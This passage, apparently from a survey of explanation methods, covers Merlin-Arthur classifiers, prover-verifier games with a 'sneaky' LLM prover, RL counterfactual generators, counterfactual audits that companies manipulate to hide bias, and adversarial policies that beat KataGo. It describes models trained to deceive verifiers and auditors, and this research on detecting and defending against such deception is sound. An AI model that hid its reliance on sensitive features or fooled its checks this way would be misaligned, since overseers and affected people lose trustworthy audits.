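The first term is large when Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's features, and the second is large when Arthur names a wrong class from Morgana's. Abstaining adds a lot to the first term but nothing to the second. The weight γ balances the two terms, and Wäldchen and colleagues kept it above 0.5 to favour resistance to Morgana.

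They illustrate the effect with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would learn the code and classify perfectly, although neither patch is evidence for either class. But Morgana can then show the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur does better by answering "Don't know!" to both sea and sky. This makes Merlin's code useless, so Merlin has to show something that boats have and islands lack.

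The one-pixel code for digits would fail in the same way. Every image has a pixel in every position, so Morgana can show the pixel whose position stands for a different digit.

Morgana can also expose a missing branching feature. In the three-coin example without noise, c determines whether the label equals a or b. If Merlin shows only the relevant coin, Arthur learns to repeat its value. Half the time the other coin has the opposite value, and Morgana can show that one. Arthur then has to reject single coins, so Merlin must show c as well. If the rules allow only one coin, no strategy keeps both kinds of error low, and the poor scores indicate that the explanation is too short.

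### The bound on information

Completeness is how often Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's features. Soundness is how often Arthur either names the correct class or abstains when given Morgana's features. Wäldchen and colleagues measure both on test data and use the result for whichever class is worse. Both measures are needed because Merlin and Arthur can reach perfect completeness by using a code, and an Arthur that always abstains is perfectly sound.

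What they want to know is the precision of Merlin's features. Take an input, let Merlin select features from it, and find all the inputs that contain the same features with the same values. Precision is the share of these that belong to the same class as the original, averaged over inputs. It doesn't depend on which features Merlin would have selected from the other inputs, so a code cannot raise it. For two classes, the theorem is:

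precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

Here ε_c is the completeness error, ε_s is the soundness error, and B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The correlation factor κ describes how features cluster in the data, and α is Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's. The features then carry at least H − H_b(precision) bits of information about the class. H is the initial uncertainty about the class, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes, and H_b(p) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

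Suppose the classes are equally common and both errors are 5 per cent. The guarantee then depends on κ and α:

| κ | α | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.19 | no guarantee |

Arthur's measured performance is the same in every row. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, so users of the bound usually have to assume favourable values.

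### Correlated features and a weak opponent

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ, which they call asymmetric feature correlation, with 14 imaginary pictures. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the second class, six pictures each show a different one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Every fish and fruit appears once in each class, so no single fish or fruit is evidence for either class.

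Merlin can still show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This fails only on the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can exploit it. Both error rates are therefore one in seven, although precision is only 0.5. With the true κ of 6, the bound correctly gives a minimum precision of 0.36. Assuming a κ of 1 would give a minimum of 0.71, which is above the actual precision.

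The only general limit on κ is the number of features that one input can contain. For image patches of a fixed size, that limit is roughly the number of pixels, and a κ in the hundreds would make the bound useless unless Morgana almost never succeeded. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that Merlin would struggle to find such a misleading set of features in training, especially one that also worked on new data. Wäldchen studied how hard this search is in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023). A search that is hard in general may still be easy on a particular dataset.

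The other unknown, α, compares how often the two selectors succeed on inputs that contain a feature Merlin could use. Morgana only has to find these features in the wrong class about as often as Merlin finds them in the right one. With 14 attributes, there are only 3,432 ways to show seven, so Morgana can try them all, but images have too many possible selections for this.

Wäldchen and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which any practical Morgana would fail. Images in one class have a few non-zero pixels that add up to a fixed number, and each has a partner in the other class with the same pixels and many other non-zero ones. Merlin only has to show the non-zero pixels of the first image, but to fool Arthur, Morgana would have to find a subset of the partner's pixels with the right sum, a problem with no known efficient solution. Arthur would therefore classify perfectly, even though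 the features he sees for the first class carry no information about the label. They expect this to be less of a problem with real data, and recommend a Morgana at least as powerful as Merlin.

### Tests on census records and images

Wäldchen and colleagues tried to make the system hide discrimination. They trained Arthur on census records to accept only men, and let Merlin show one attribute per person, with a penalty for showing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur used that choice to tell the sexes apart. When training also required soundness, Merlin showed sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 per cent, so the discrimination stopped.

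The same kind of manipulation worked on six standard explanation methods. Ordinary networks trained to hide their reliance on sex still predicted it with over 98 per cent accuracy, but none of the methods highlighted it strongly.

For the census test, Wäldchen and colleagues had removed marital status and family relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When they put these back, Merlin hid sex and Arthur still reached 71 per cent, mostly from the relationship attribute. That attribute carries information about sex, so the result is consistent with the theorem, but a person still has to decide whether using it is discrimination.

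They tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. These images are simple enough that several often share the pixels Merlin selected, so they could count how many of those images belonged to the same class. Measured precision was always above the bound calculated with favourable assumptions about κ and α. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections but far too low for small ones. This is encouraging, but in more complex images a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably appear only once, so nobody can check precision by counting.

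Turan and colleagues found that the pixel version also performs poorly on harder images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its soundness was 96.3 per cent but its completeness was only 15.3 per cent. Their own system first converts each photograph into scores for concepts described in words, and Merlin and Morgana then select 32 of these. On CIFAR-100, soundness rose to almost 100 per cent and completeness to 83.3 per cent, slightly above an ordinary network's accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, completeness was 67.0 per cent, compared with an ordinary network's accuracy of 76.0 per cent. But the concept scores vary continuously, so two photographs rarely share the same values and precision is again hard to measure. Turan and colleagues therefore use the theorem as motivation and don't calculate the bound.

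Morgana also does little to protect against misleading patterns in the data. Turan and colleagues trained their system on pictures of geometric objects in which an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour grey, always accompanied one class. When they removed the pattern, accuracy fell from 99.4 to 94.2 per cent, a larger drop than for a comparable network trained without Morgana. Morgana helped once 1 per cent of the training pictures lacked the pattern.

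### Which models the guarantee covers

The theorem treats Arthur as any function that takes part of an input and either returns one of two classes or abstains. It doesn't require Arthur to have trained against Morgana, so in principle it could be applied to an existing model. But an ordinary classifier cannot abstain and has not learned to handle inputs that are mostly missing. Morgana would probably fool it easily, and the bound would then guarantee nothing, so in practice the guarantee is limited to classifiers trained inside the game.

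Researchers could instead train a new Arthur to predict a fixed target's outputs. The bound would then show that Merlin's features carry information about those outputs, but not that the target used them. EVAL-X has the same limitation.

Training the classifier, Arthur, in the game largely avoids this problem because Arthur receives only the selected features. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial hiring systems. An auditor would test a company's Arthur with an independent Morgana and, if Morgana failed to mislead it, check Merlin's features for race, sex or close substitutes. The auditor would need as much computing power as the company used for Merlin, and the company would have to train its system in the game from the start. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also notes that machine-learning researchers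 have mainly used such games for training.

### Other opponents for feature selectors

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already used an adversarial selector on product reviews. For the positive class, one selector picks words from positive reviews and another picks words from negative ones. A third network is trained to tell from the words alone whether the review was positive or negative, and the second selector is trained to fool it. Picking a comma as a code for "positive" fails because the second selector can pick commas from negative reviews too. The first selector does best by picking words that are common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones.

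Their proof assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary phrases such as "not great", and Wäldchen and colleagues introduced κ partly to avoid the assumption. In Chang and colleagues' tests on book reviews, 68.7 per cent of the selected words fell in passages marked as relevant, against 55.1 per cent for a selector and predictor trained without an opponent. Their method also did best on five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews. These scores measure agreement with human annotations, so they are evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

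*Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) applies adversarial training to an existing model. An opponent is trained to reproduce the target's output from the features that the explainer left out, and success suggests that the explainer missed something important. This suits an audit better because the target doesn't change, but an opponent that receives only the omitted features may not detect a code in the selected ones. Wäldchen and colleagues show this for a similar design with four short film reviews. The selector includes the word "The" to signal that the classifier should reverse the sentiment. The selections identify the class perfectly and the remaining words don't help identify it, yet every selected phrase occurs equally often in both classes.

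### Helpful and deceptive language models

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses written solutions to school mathematics problems in place of selected features. A language model plays two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince a smaller verifier model, and the sneaky prover is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats. Completeness now means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect solutions.

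Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People given 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work. By contrast, a model trained only to get the right answer eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions.

The relative size of the models mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It was unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, although they may also have chosen poor training settings. With a different reward, the verifier did not consistently become harder for the sneaky prover to fool. The researchers think the prover's two roles had developed distinct writing styles,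 which would let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

A checkable solution does not necessarily explain the model. Kirchner and colleagues say it lets a reader verify the answer while ignoring how the prover reached it. Their training also needs problems with known answers, and researchers rarely know why a model made a decision.

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) brings the method closer to that question. Its Arthur is a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Merlin supplies helpful evidence, Morgana supplies misleading text, and Arthur is trained without information about where the text came from. In an online account of the paper, Parcalabescu describes its aims as checking whether a model used the document it received and training the model to do so.

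Making solutions checkable also reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' model had 60 per cent accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. Its method removes this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper proves that the game's equilibria are exactly the translators whose output is both checkable and faithful to the solver's solution. The translator explains another model's work in the ordinary sense, but it is faithful to what the solver wrote, which may leave out part of how the solver found the answer.

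## Generators that edit an input until the decision changes

A counterfactual generator edits the input and runs the target model again, and the target's own output determines whether the edit worked. There is no second model with which the generator could develop a private code, and any edit that changes the decision shows a real fact about how the target behaves. But the generator's training determines which of the many possible edits people see.

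### Training a generator by trial and error

Many methods for finding counterfactuals need the target's gradients, which models built from decision trees don't have. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an amortized explainer that learns only from the target's outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward.

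The generator receives a state consisting of the original input, the target's decision on it, the requested decision, and a list of constraints. A constraint might let age rise by at most five years or keep marital status fixed.

The generator edits an input indirectly, through an autoencoder that the researchers train first. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the input from that list. For census records, the list has 15 numbers. The generator outputs a new list, the decoder turns it into an edited record, and a final step forces the record to obey the constraints. When the target is a classifier, the reward is 1 if the target gives the edited record the requested decision and 0 if it doesn't.

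The training algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses two networks. The actor is the generator, and the critic predicts the reward. After a short period of purely random attempts, training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a batch of records and picks a requested decision and constraints for each at random.
2. The actor proposes a new list of numbers for each record, and the program adds a little noise so that training also tries nearby edits.
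3. The decoder produces the edited records, the target classifies them, and the program stores each attempt with its reward.
4. The critic trains on a random sample of stored attempts to predict their rewards.
5. The actor trains to minimise −Q + λₛ · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_consistency.

Q is the reward that the critic predicts for the actor's proposal. L_sparsity measures the size of the edit by adding up the changes to numerical and categorical features. L_consistency penalises unrealistic edits by measuring how far the list the actor proposed is from the list produced by encoding the edited record again. A large gap suggests that the record is unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

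The actor is trained with gradients, which the target may not provide, so it learns from a critic that approximates the target. Anyone can still run the finished edit through the target itself.

Samoilescu and colleagues tested the generator on five datasets with five kinds of classifier. It obtained the requested decision for 98 to 99 per cent of records on four datasets and 87 per cent on the fifth, which had seven classes. DiCE, an established method, succeeded for 93 to 100 per cent of records when it changed features at random, but its edits to numerical features in the census data were about nine times as large. The generator took a few seconds to process up to 1,000 records, whereas the researchers allowed the other methods up to ten seconds per record. Making the edits smaller made the generator somewhat less reliable. In one comparison, raising λₛ from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the average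 numerical change from 0.38 to 0.23 and the success rate from 99.0 to 97.2 per cent.

### Adding the current decision to the state

In *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026), the generator raises or lowers one feature by a fixed amount at each step, checks the target model's decision, and continues until the decision flips or it reaches the step limit. A flip earns 10 points, minus much smaller penalties for the number of features changed and the distance from the original input.

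The paper's contribution is to include the target's current decision in the generator's state. This raised the success rate on all seven datasets compared with an otherwise identical generator, for example from 88 to 95 per cent on census records and from 91 to 99 per cent on credit defaults. The edits also changed fewer features on five of the datasets. With only two classes, the decision stays the same until the last step, so including it probably helps by indicating whether to push towards approval or refusal.

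Samoilescu and colleagues' method already included the target's decision in its state, although Saleem and colleagues describe this as new to counterfactual methods that use reinforcement learning. DiCE and an earlier reinforcement-learning method, ReLAX, were also more reliable than the new generator, succeeding on every record in the datasets where Saleem and colleagues report results for them.

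The researchers then used two standard feature-importance methods, SHAP and LIME, to explain the generator's choices. SHAP ranked the target's decision as the biggest influence for five datasets and LIME did so for four, but only two datasets were in both groups. Retraining the generator without the target's decision as an input gives better evidence that the decision matters.

### One loan, three explanations

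*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that researchers still often look for the closest input that flips the decision. The choice of distance measure can completely change the explanation.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when

2 × income + savings − 3 × missed payments ≥ 10

with money in units of 10,000. An applicant has an income of 4, savings of 2 and one missed payment, so the score is 8 + 2 − 3 = 7. Three changes would each add the missing 3 points: raising income by 1.5, raising savings by 3, or removing the missed payment. The table compares their costs when distance is the sum of the changes.

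| Measure of distance | Income +1.5 | Savings +3 | Missed payments −1 | Edit selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | Missed payments |
| Divided by feature ranges of 20, 50 and 5 | 0.075 | 0.06 | 0.2 | Savings |
| Plain, with payment history fixed | 1.5 | 3 | Not allowed | Income |

All three explanations are true but incomplete. An applicant who hears only about savings might conclude that savings matter most to the bank, although the model gives each unit of income twice the weight. The search's choice also depends on the unit of money. If the bank counted in units of 100,000, the plain distances would be 0.15, 0.3 and 1, and the search would select income instead of the missed payment, even though the model would be the same.

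A trained generator has such choices built into its penalties. Samoilescu and colleagues standardise each numerical feature, so a given change is penalised more if the feature varies little in the data. Their generator always returns the same single edit for a given request. Varying the constraints at random produces a wider range of edits but lowers the success rate, which fell from 87 to 77 per cent on the seven-class dataset.

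### Edits that the decoder cannot produce

A generator that works through an autoencoder can propose only inputs that the decoder can produce. Suppose that savings were always half of income among the bank's past customers, and that the autoencoder learned to store both as one number. With payment history fixed, the only available edit raises both together, and raising income by 1.2 and savings by 0.6 brings the score to 10. No amount of training would make the generator propose raising savings alone, so a reader might wrongly conclude that savings alone could not secure the loan. Raising only savings by hand and running the target on the result would show whether it could.

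The compression is much more severe for images. Samoilescu and colleagues' autoencoder reduces a photograph of a face from 49,152 numbers (128 by 128 colour pixels) to 128, so some detail disappears even when the generator changes nothing. Anyone who compared an edited face with the original photograph could mistake the decoder's errors for reasons behind the decision, so the researchers compare each edited face with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original. They acknowledge that the autoencoder's quality limits the method.

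*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) shows how much an edited image can depend on the method used to produce it. The paper uses three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into an image that its classifier would call a 7. The first result was almost indistinguishable from the original, the second looked like an adversarial example, and the third, which used a separate generative model, looked most like a real 7. The classifier labelled all three as 7s with high confidence. The third image's realism comes from the generative model, so it is little evidence of what the classifier has learned.

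Their remedy is to take the standard of realism from the target. They call a counterfactual faithful if it resembles the inputs that the target associates with the requested class, and their search favours such inputs. If the target associates strange-looking images with a 7, the counterfactual should look strange too. This removes the outside model's influence, but the search needs the target's gradients, which Samoilescu and colleagues designed their method to do without. The search also still returns only some of the edits that would work.

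### Can people use counterfactuals to find a flaw?

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether non-experts could detect a faulty game-playing program from edited pictures of the game. The study used two agents, networks that choose an action from the current picture, trained to play the Atari game Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship and shoots at descending aliens. One agent was normal. The researchers had masked the ship in the other's input, but the two scored about equally well.

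One generator redraws a frame so that the agent should choose a different action. An encoder compresses the frame, and a second network is trained to predict the agent's action from the compressed version. The encoder is trained to make those predictions fail, which removes information about the action. The generator must then get that information from a separate input, the agent's probabilities for each action. To create a counterfactual, the researchers shift those probabilities towards another action and have the generator redraw the frame.

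Sixty people first watched a video of each agent and guessed which agent was faulty and which of four objects it could not detect: the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. They then studied ten frames from each agent beside counterfactual frames, with the differences highlighted, and noted which objects each agent seemed to use. After seeing a chart of their own notes, they guessed again. Half saw generated counterfactuals. For the other half, the researchers searched 25 million real frames for the closest one in which the agent took a different action.

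| Counterfactuals | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Also named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the fault after watching only the videos, and random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Real frames probably did worse because they often differed from the original in many ways at once, so participants couldn't tell which difference mattered.

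The generated frames contained errors. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished, and in another game, Seaquest, the generator drew two submarines although its training data never contained more than one. Olson and colleagues also used a different training setting for the faulty agent to make the edits more visible. An auditor who didn't know which agent was faulty would have had no reason to do this.

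A later test casts doubt on how the frames helped. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) retrained Olson and colleagues' generator with its published code and ran the edited frames through the agents. For the two Space Invaders agents, only 17 and 18 per cent of the edits produced the requested action, about what chance would give with six possible actions. The test gave the agents four copies of one edited frame instead of the four successive frames they normally receive, which may have lowered these figures.

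If most of the frames in the original study were equally ineffective, participants found the fault from pictures that didn't produce the actions on their labels. Huber and colleagues suggest this was possible because the generator tends to leave alone whatever doesn't affect the agent's action. The ship never moved in the faulty agent's edited frames, and participants only had to notice this. A generator that was bad at redrawing ships would also have left the ship in place, making a healthy agent look faulty. The normal agent is therefore an important control, and its edited frames did sometimes alter the ship.

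Huber and colleagues' generator treats each of the agent's actions as a picture style and learns to translate a frame from one style to another. Its edits led the agent to choose the requested action in 46 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for the older generator. During training, the generator gets its feedback from a second network that learns to predict the agent's action, so some of the failures may be edits for which this network would have predicted the requested action but the agent chose another.

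For their user study, the researchers trained three Pacman agents with different rewards: one for the game's normal score, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants studied five frames per agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy, for a maximum of three points. They were not asked to find a faulty agent. The average score was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with counterfactuals from the older generator and 1.65 with those from the new one. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people in the last group and nobody in the first, partly because they dropped people who had ignored the counterfactuals. This may exaggerate the benefit.

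Participants with counterfactuals were no better at choosing the agent that would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowing which strategy works in Pacman. In *ACTER* (2024), which explains failures by changing an agent's earlier actions, people identified the right correction in 42.6 per cent of cases with counterfactuals and 42.2 per cent with another kind of explanation. The evidence that counterfactuals help people is therefore strongest for spotting an object that an agent ignores. That evidence also comes from simple settings. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to such agents only in environments like Atari games and grid worlds.

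### Targets built to mislead the search

A company that expects an audit could train its model so that the generator finds reassuring counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this for audits that compare how much members of two groups must change to get a favourable decision. In these audits, changes of roughly equal size suggest that the model treats the groups alike.

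The attack exploits searches that start at a person's record and repeatedly take small steps that improve the objective. Such a search stops when no small step helps, even if a solution much closer to the record exists elsewhere. Slack and colleagues trained networks so that searches from ordinary records stop far away, at about the same distance for both groups. If someone first makes a small, fixed adjustment to the records of the favoured group, the search finds a much closer solution. In one loan example, the adjustment changed a man's age by half a year.

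The first stage of training finds a small nudge and a set of weights with which the model predicts accurately and gives nudged records a favourable decision. The second stage keeps the nudge fixed and adjusts the weights so that the edits needed to change a decision look equal in size for ordinary records and small for nudged ones.

On data about crime in US communities, one standard search found edits with an average size of 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. With the nudge, the average for the other communities fell to 1.8. The manipulated model was 80.9 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 per cent for an unmanipulated one. Across four search methods and two datasets, the nudge reduced the average edit size by a factor of 1.8 to 20.

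Every edit the auditor received would have changed the decision, but the error was to treat each one as the smallest edit that would. Because the nudge is small, a community could make it along with other changes, so a small edit to the ordinary record would also have changed the decision, but the search missed it.

Slack and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Starting the search elsewhere.** Adding random noise to the starting point cut the twentyfold reduction to 1.2. The manipulated model's accuracy also fell to 75.3 per cent, a cost that falls on the manipulator. Starting from the average favourable record hardly helped, with a reduction of 16.9.
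- **Searching fewer features.** The attack weakened as the researchers removed features from the search, going from 99 down to 59. But an auditor who does this can no longer learn whether the removed features matter.
- **Using a smaller target.** A network with a quarter of the parameters was much harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80 to 72 per cent. The company usually chooses the size of the model, so an auditor may not have this option.

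The attack assumes that the company knows the search method, so an auditor could also keep the method secret. Slack and colleagues doubt that this is always realistic, because regulators often publish their tests. They leave open whether a model trained to fool one search would fool another.

They didn't attack trained generators like Samoilescu and colleagues'. Their training procedure relies on a formula for how the search's stopping point moves when the target's weights change, and a generator that produces its edit in one pass has no such stopping point. The random attempts in the generator's training might also find the small edits that change the decision. This doesn't prove that trained generators are safe, because a company could still look for weaknesses in the critic or the decoder.

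*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys newer methods that guarantee that an edit will keep working after the owner retrains the model, or that a whole region of edits will survive small disturbances. These guarantees protect an applicant who follows the advice and then finds that the bank has updated its model. An auditor facing a manipulated model instead needs a guarantee that no much smaller edit exists. Without one, the auditor can at least repeat the search from many random starting points and keep the smallest edit found for each person.

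## An opponent trained to beat the Go program KataGo

A counterfactual generator looks for an edit that changes one decision. A program that plays a board game makes more than a hundred decisions in a row, and a flaw in its play may only show after a long series of unusual moves by its opponent. Researchers can search for such flaws by training a second program to play against the first and rewarding it for winning. They call the second program an adversarial policy, where "policy" means a rule for choosing actions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) applied this method to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

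Training an opponent against KataGo revealed two ways to beat it. One depended on how computers score a finished game, and the other on a shape that KataGo misjudges so badly that human players can exploit it too. The opponent produced only moves, so people had to work out from the game records what its wins depended on.

### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its stones and the empty points that it alone surrounds. Human players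 first remove the stones they agree are dead, meaning unable to escape capture. Computer programs usually score the board automatically under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave dead stones on the board, so an uncaptured dead stone can stop the opponent from counting the empty points around it.

KataGo learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play directly from these move probabilities, or it can first search by trying moves and likely replies. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits.

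### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights, had the adversary play against it, and trained the adversary only on its own moves. The adversary started from random weights, partly to encourage it to explore rather than just become another strong Go player. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

The adversary also searches before each move. A program that trains against itself can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, but this adversary would predict KataGo's replies badly. At each point in the search where KataGo is to move, it therefore samples a reply from KataGo's network. At its own turns, it explores the move c with the highest value of:

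V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions already explored after c, and π(c) is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to c. S(c) is the number of positions explored after c, and S is the number explored from the current position. Both counts exclude positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended. The second term favours plausible moves that the search has explored little, and α sets the weight of that term.

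This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the compute required by the number of visits.

A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so it rarely gets the reward for winning. It can still learn from lost games, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point. The researchers also used a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents, starting with an early version of KataGo and switching to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. For the second adversary, they then increased the newest version's search in stages to 131,072 visits and raised the required win rate to 75 per cent.

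### Winning by an early pass

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the newest KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary scores its corner because it contains no KataGo stones, while KataGo gets nothing for its unsecured territory because the adversary has stones there. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After its final move, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent and predicted an average margin of 134.5 points.

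The first version of the research, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), reported only this kind of win, and people disagreed about whether it revealed a flaw in KataGo's play. A human player might well have passed in the same position, since under human rules the scattered stones are dead and KataGo has won. Some people suspected that KataGo had learned to pass as humans do, or that somebody had configured it to. In that case, the adversary would have exploited the rules without exposing a weakness at Go.

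Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and the researchers had switched off the options for more human-like passing. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that these rules made up a few per cent of its training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent if rule sets with only small, irrelevant differences are included. In an online comment, Wang accepted that the win relied on a technicality, but said that KataGo's training had covered it and that the program avoided the mistake when it searched more.

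A commenter in an online discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* pointed out that KataGo had trained on modified Tromp-Taylor rules, which do not require players to capture dead stones inside their territory. The modification changes play only in decisions about passing, which the adversary exploited. The 2023 paper uses the modified rules. These rules automatically remove dead stones only from areas so secure that their owner could pass on every turn without losing them, and KataGo passed before its territory was that secure.

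So KataGo did make a mistake under the rules it was given, but the mistake was about when to stop playing and is weak evidence of how well KataGo judges a fight. The mistake also became less common with a little more search. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent when KataGo used 8 visits. An adversary that modelled KataGo's search accurately won 88 per cent of games at 8 visits, but only 8 per cent at 16.

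To test whether passing caused the losses, the researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass while the result was still open. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games, which confirmed the explanation. The patch also removed the easiest way to win, so a new search would have to find another.

### The circular group

Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones.

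| KataGo's search | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The games against the original version matter because the patch had created a new flaw. In some positions, whichever side moves first loses stones, so both sides should pass, but the patched KataGo often could not pass. Another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo, learned to set up these positions. It beat the patched version but lost to the original, so the fault it had found was in the researchers' patch, not in KataGo.

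A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game won by the second adversary. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. At move 20, the adversary began building a small group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones went on to form a ring around it. From move 74, the adversary gradually surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In most games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99 per cent most of the time and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

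The adversary took a long time to find this strategy. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Capturing rings became the adversary's main method at around 270 million steps, but it did not win consistently against search until nearly 500 million. If researchers had never moved on to KataGo with search, they might have concluded that its main problem was failing to notice when large groups were short of liberties.

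The win rates also depend on the adversary's own mistakes. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, but the expert found that in five of those nine it had reached a winning position and then blundered. In all five, the adversary found the right move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. The adversary therefore reached a winning position in at least 46 of the 50 games.

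More search does help KataGo. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, the expert found the last position from which it could still have won. KataGo had used 1,600 visits in these games, and with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But the final adversary set deeper traps. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 1 billion visits on five positions from games it had lost to this adversary, it chose a losing move every time.

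### Checking the finding

The adversaries' wins over KataGo must come from a weakness specific to KataGo or to programs like it, because both adversaries are poor Go players overall. A co-author who was a novice beat both, and the project's *Human games* page lists wins over the first one by 314.5 and 253.5 points. The researchers also put the second adversary on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a beginner. KataGo easily beats people who can beat these adversaries.

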